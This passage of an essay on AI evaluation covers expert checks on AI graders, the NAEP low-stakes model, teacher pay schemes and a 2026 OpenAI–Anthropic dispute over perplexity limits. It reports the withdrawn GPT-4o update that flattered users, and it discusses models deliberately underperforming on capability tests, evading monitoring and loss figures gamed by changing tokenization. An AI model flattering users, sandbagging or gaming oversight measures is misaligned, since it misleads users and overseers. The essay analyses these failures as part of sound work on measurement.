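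Experts can also check a sample of an AI grader's decisions. Suppose the grader accepts 180 of 1,000 pieces of work. Experts examine 60 of those at random and accept only 20, then examine 80 of the rejected pieces and accept none. The best estimate is that 60 of the 1,000 pieces are acceptable, or 6% instead of 18%. The experts have read only 140 pieces to reach it. The estimate is rough, because 80 pieces are too few to rule out good work among the other 740 rejected pieces. Experts would need to repeat the check for each new model, since the adjustment that worked for older models on the Remote Labor Index failed for newer ones.

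Expert judgement also needs checking. METR checked software maintainers by giving them some human-written code that their projects had already accepted. The managers in Pakistan could watch the same teachers all year. An expert who sees one finished report from an AI agent has much less evidence, and may miss a fabricated source that a colleague working beside the agent would have noticed.

Good judgement also helps only if someone acts on it. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update did well in automatic tests, and users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it should have paid more attention to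 the testers, and that it had no specific test for flattery.

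## Lower stakes and separate measures as remedies

An expert's opinion, like a test score, comes under pressure when a product launch or a pay rise depends on it. Another remedy is to keep at least one measure with no rewards or penalties attached. American schools have had such a measure since 1969 in NAEP, the federal test that researchers used to check the states' own results.

### Why one test can't easily do both jobs

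Governments use school tests both to find out whether pupils are learning more than before and to reward or penalize their teachers. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System to Pursue Two Objectives* (2013), the economist Derek Neal argued that each use needs its own kind of test.

Test makers repeat some questions and keep the format steady so that officials can compare results from one year to the next. But once pay or penalties depend on those results, the same repetition helps teachers coach their pupils for the test.

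Neal proposed two testing systems. A consistent test with no stakes would track what pupils know, and a less predictable test would determine rewards. He thought each would probably be more accurate than a single test used for both purposes.

### How NAEP keeps the stakes low

NAEP already does the first of these jobs. For each state, grade and subject, it tests about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools, an average of only 17 or 18 pupils per school. Each pupil takes only part of the test. If 150 questions are divided into ten blocks of 15 and each pupil answers two blocks, each pupil answers only 30 questions. But about 350 pupils answer each block, so the state learns how its pupils do on all 150.

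Thirty questions are too few to measure one pupil's attainment accurately, so NAEP's statisticians generate several plausible scores for each pupil and combine the results to estimate how scores are distributed in large groups. Schools receive no scores, so a head teacher would gain nothing by coaching the whole year group for NAEP.

The law also helps by forbidding federal officials to use NAEP to reward or punish pupils, teachers, schools or districts. Since No Child Left Behind, states that want federal money for poor pupils have had to take part in its reading and mathematics tests. A state therefore can't easily withdraw because it fears the results, as one district did from the 1991 study of score inflation.

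The main drawback of testing only a sample of pupils is lower precision. If 1,750 pupils were a simple random sample, a state's average would have a typical error of 1/√1750, or 0.024 standard deviations. A change between two years combines two such errors, giving a typical error of 0.034. The real figure is around 0.047, partly because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. Halving it would take roughly four times as many pupils. This is why NAEP's two-year trends for single states are unreliable. NAEP also can't help a parent to choose a school or an official to find a failing one.

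Officials can recover some precision by using both tests together. Reardon and colleagues found that an adjusted trend from a state's own test is sometimes closer to the true NAEP trend than NAEP's measured trend is, because nearly every pupil takes the state test. Part of the adjustment is to subtract the amount by which state tests usually overstate gains, which nobody would know without NAEP. For example, if a state's scores rise by 0.08 standard deviations in two years and the usual overstatement is 0.05, a better first guess is 0.03.

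### Paying teachers by rank

Basing teachers' rewards on an unpredictable test is harder, because the scores from different years aren't comparable. Barlevy and Neal's *Pay for Percentile* (2012) avoids this problem by proposing a scheme that compares each pupil with pupils in other schools who started the year at a similar level, and pays the teacher according to the pupil's rank in that group.

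Suppose a girl is compared with 20 similar pupils and outscores 14 of them. Her teacher receives 70% of the largest possible bonus for her. If a much harder test had lowered everyone's score by 15 points, she would still have outscored 14, and the bonus would be the same. The state can therefore write a new test every year, even in a new format, without linking it to the old one. There is also no pass mark, so teachers have no special reason to concentrate on pupils just below one.

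Barlevy and Neal proved that if groups are evenly matched, the bonus is a suitable size, and certain other conditions hold, teachers would choose the amount of effort that is best for society. The result depends on the test rewarding the right things, and paying for rank in mathematics still gives a school a reason to cut history.

Ranks also can't show whether education is improving. If every pupil learned twice as much, half would still rank below the median. A government that paid teachers this way would need something like NAEP to find out whether the payments were improving education.

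The field trials have had mixed results. *Pay by Design* (Loyalka and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in 216 schools in western China, where pay for percentile raised mathematics scores by about 0.15 standard deviations. The scheme did better than paying for the class's average score or average gain, and pupils of all levels benefited.

In *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (2023), Mbiti, Romero and Schipper report a less favourable result from Tanzania. They compared pay for percentile with a simpler scheme that cost about the same and paid teachers when pupils reached set levels of proficiency. Both raised scores, and the simpler scheme was at least as effective. Teachers may respond less to a bonus when they can't work out how to earn it.

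In rural Uganda, Gilligan and colleagues found no overall improvement in mathematics (*Educator Incentives and Educational Triage in Rural Primary Schools*, 2022). But fewer pupils dropped out, and attendance the following year was about 60% instead of 56%. Schools there often push weak pupils out before the national exam, and the scheme gave teachers a reason to keep them. The benefits were concentrated in schools with mathematics textbooks.

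These trials lasted only a year or two and mainly tested whether the bonuses raised achievement. They provide little evidence on one of the scheme's main attractions, that changing the test every year would prevent coaching in the long run.

### What separation would mean for AI

For an AI developer, a separate measure would be a test that it never uses to train a model or to choose between versions of a model. Choosing between versions can inflate a score even without any training on the test, as the private testing on Chatbot Arena showed. Hiding the questions isn't enough to prevent this. If a developer makes 50 small changes to a model, gets a score after each, and keeps the changes that raise the score, it has fitted the model to the hidden questions.

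An outside evaluator could prevent this by reporting late or reporting only averages. For instance, it could publish the average tact of the five leading chatbots every three months. The public would learn whether chatbots were becoming more tactful, but no developer would have a number to advertise or tune a model against. Imprecision would be less of a problem than it is for NAEP, because models are much easier to retest than pupils.

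But an average doesn't help a company decide which chatbot to buy, and a delayed result may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. An average can also hide one dangerous model among several safe ones. Anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs that model's results quickly, so AI would need both kinds of measurement, as schools do.

Parts of these remedies exist in 2026. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test leading models but don't sell competing ones. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) resembles NAEP in one respect, since it used tests of many models to describe overall progress and did not rank companies. Most outside results are closer to school league tables. For example, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis publish scores for named models, which helps customers but gives developers a reason to care about the score.

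Developers still do much of the testing themselves, and outsiders usually need their permission to examine an unreleased model. An evaluator that publishes embarrassing results may worry about being refused access next time. A government could remove that worry by requiring developers to grant access, as Congress required states to take part in NAEP.

Money is another obstacle to anonymous monitoring. Esposito and Zhang describe benchmark scores as the numbers that appear in press releases and regulatory filings. A high score can attract customers and investors, but a developer that takes part in anonymous monitoring helps pay for it and gets no score to announce.

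### Perplexity as a yardstick

A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 shows what can happen when people propose turning a monitoring measure into a limit. The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in fragments, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. Researchers calculate the model's loss by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct fragment, averaging the results and reversing the sign. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. If a model always gives the correct fragment a 50% chance, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

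On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. The table gives the figures reported in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and, for GPT-4, in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The second column assumes natural logarithms, which are standard.

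| Point in OpenAI's progress | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Models begin to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits a week later, with safeguards required before each step up.

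Perplexity has advantages as a monitor. It doesn't reach a ceiling the way scores on a set of exam questions do, and OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019. The company measures it on its own private code, which it keeps out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same number of chips.

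Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

The most obvious is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of capability:

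| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress of those years. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so it would have been a more informative measure in 2026.

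Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to evade. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, he argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. This is the reverse of score inflation, because a developer facing a limit would want a bad score.

A developer might meet a limit on loss just by changing how text is split into fragments. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of 100 fragments is 74, or 0.74 per fragment. If the developer uses slightly longer fragments, so that the passage contains only 95, the loss per fragment rises to 0.78, even though the model predicts the passage equally well. A developer required to stop when the loss falls below 0.76 could then carry on. Nobody can directly compare the companies' published figures either, because the companies split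 text differently and each tests on its own code.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents. Education researchers would recognize the shift to reinforcement learning as reallocation, in which effort moves to whatever the measure leaves out.

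It is hard to know how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (margin of error 35% to 75%). If that holds elsewhere, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result can be confidently extended to closed models, particularly if a limit left developers with no other way to improve them.

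Campbell's law predicts both the evasion and the shift toward reinforcement learning. While loss was a research tool, a company that distorted its figure would mainly have misled itself. If permission to train a stronger model depended on loss, the reported figure would become less accurate, and developers would change how they train models to get the figure they needed. But investors might keep a developer from overstating its loss, because a high loss would make its technology look weak.

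The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki wanted other measurements alongside loss, and Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Developers would have an incentive to distort those measures too. A developer could make a model underperform on a capability test, and one of the competitors owns the index behind Kaplan's comparison.

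The more important difference may be who does the measuring. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's essays includes outside checks, while Kaplan's mentions independent testers and evaluators working inside the companies. An outsider could calculate loss on its own secret text, and do so per character so that differences in how models split text into tokens didn't matter. The outsider would still need the model from before reinforcement learning and some assurance that the developer hadn't deliberately weakened it. Developers could also still shift effort into reinforcement learning.

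An accurate figure also wouldn't show how dangerous a model is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that perplexity describes how well a model fits particular text and doesn't directly estimate the risk of harm in use. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A limit of 0.70 might therefore take effect too late to prevent a particular danger, or much earlier than necessary.

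### Expiry dates for benchmarks

If measures decay under pressure, people could plan to replace them, as Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco recommend in an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Under their proposal, every major evaluation would expire on a set date unless reviewers confirmed that it still measured what it was meant to. Oversight bodies would also watch continually for signs of decay: scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale, leading models with nearly the same score, leaked questions, and gains that don't match real-world results.

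An expiry date would put the burden of proof on those who want to keep using a benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores only after its own audit found faulty tasks, about a year and a half after it released the benchmark. A fixed schedule would have required someone outside the company to check the benchmark, whether or not any developer wanted to know the result.

Scores can also reach the top quickly because models have really improved, as they have in mathematics. Discarding a sound test for that reason would be a mistake, although it might no longer distinguish the best models. A sudden rise is a good reason to run an audit test before deciding whether to retire a benchmark.

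Comparing scores with real-world results would be more informative, but the data are scarce. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become fairly sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped. They also point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which has makers of AI medical devices plan in advance how they will change a device and check the changes. This is a weaker precedent than they suggest, because the plan covers changes to the device and doesn't necessarily make anyone reconsider the test.

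Giving tests expiry dates makes scores harder to compare over time. When many American states adopted new tests around 2015, Reardon and colleagues could find comparable scales for only 34 of 204 possible state trends between 2013 and 2015. AI evaluators can avoid much of this problem by rerunning old models on the new test, as they can with rotating tests.

A review could also renew a benchmark whose purpose was too narrow from the start. Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks defined in advance and only 34% stated which risks they left out. A benchmark limited to known risks might measure exactly what it was designed to measure and still miss a new kind of failure. Gasser and colleagues anticipate this problem by asking reviewers to question both why people trusted a measure in the first place and whether it still works.

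Their proposals are weakest on who would do the work. The developer with the top score would want a benchmark renewed, and its rivals might want it to lapse. Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives but concede that existing institutions can't yet do the job. They also don't settle which body should have the power to retire a benchmark or who should pay for it.

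They compare the situation to the Hubble Space Telescope, which sent back blurred images after its launch in 1990. The main mirror was the wrong shape by about two microns, and the contractor had approved it using a faulty testing instrument. NASA's investigators found that simpler instruments had shown the error before launch, but the contractor had dismissed those results because the instruments were less precise. A state official can make the same objection to an unwelcome NAEP result.
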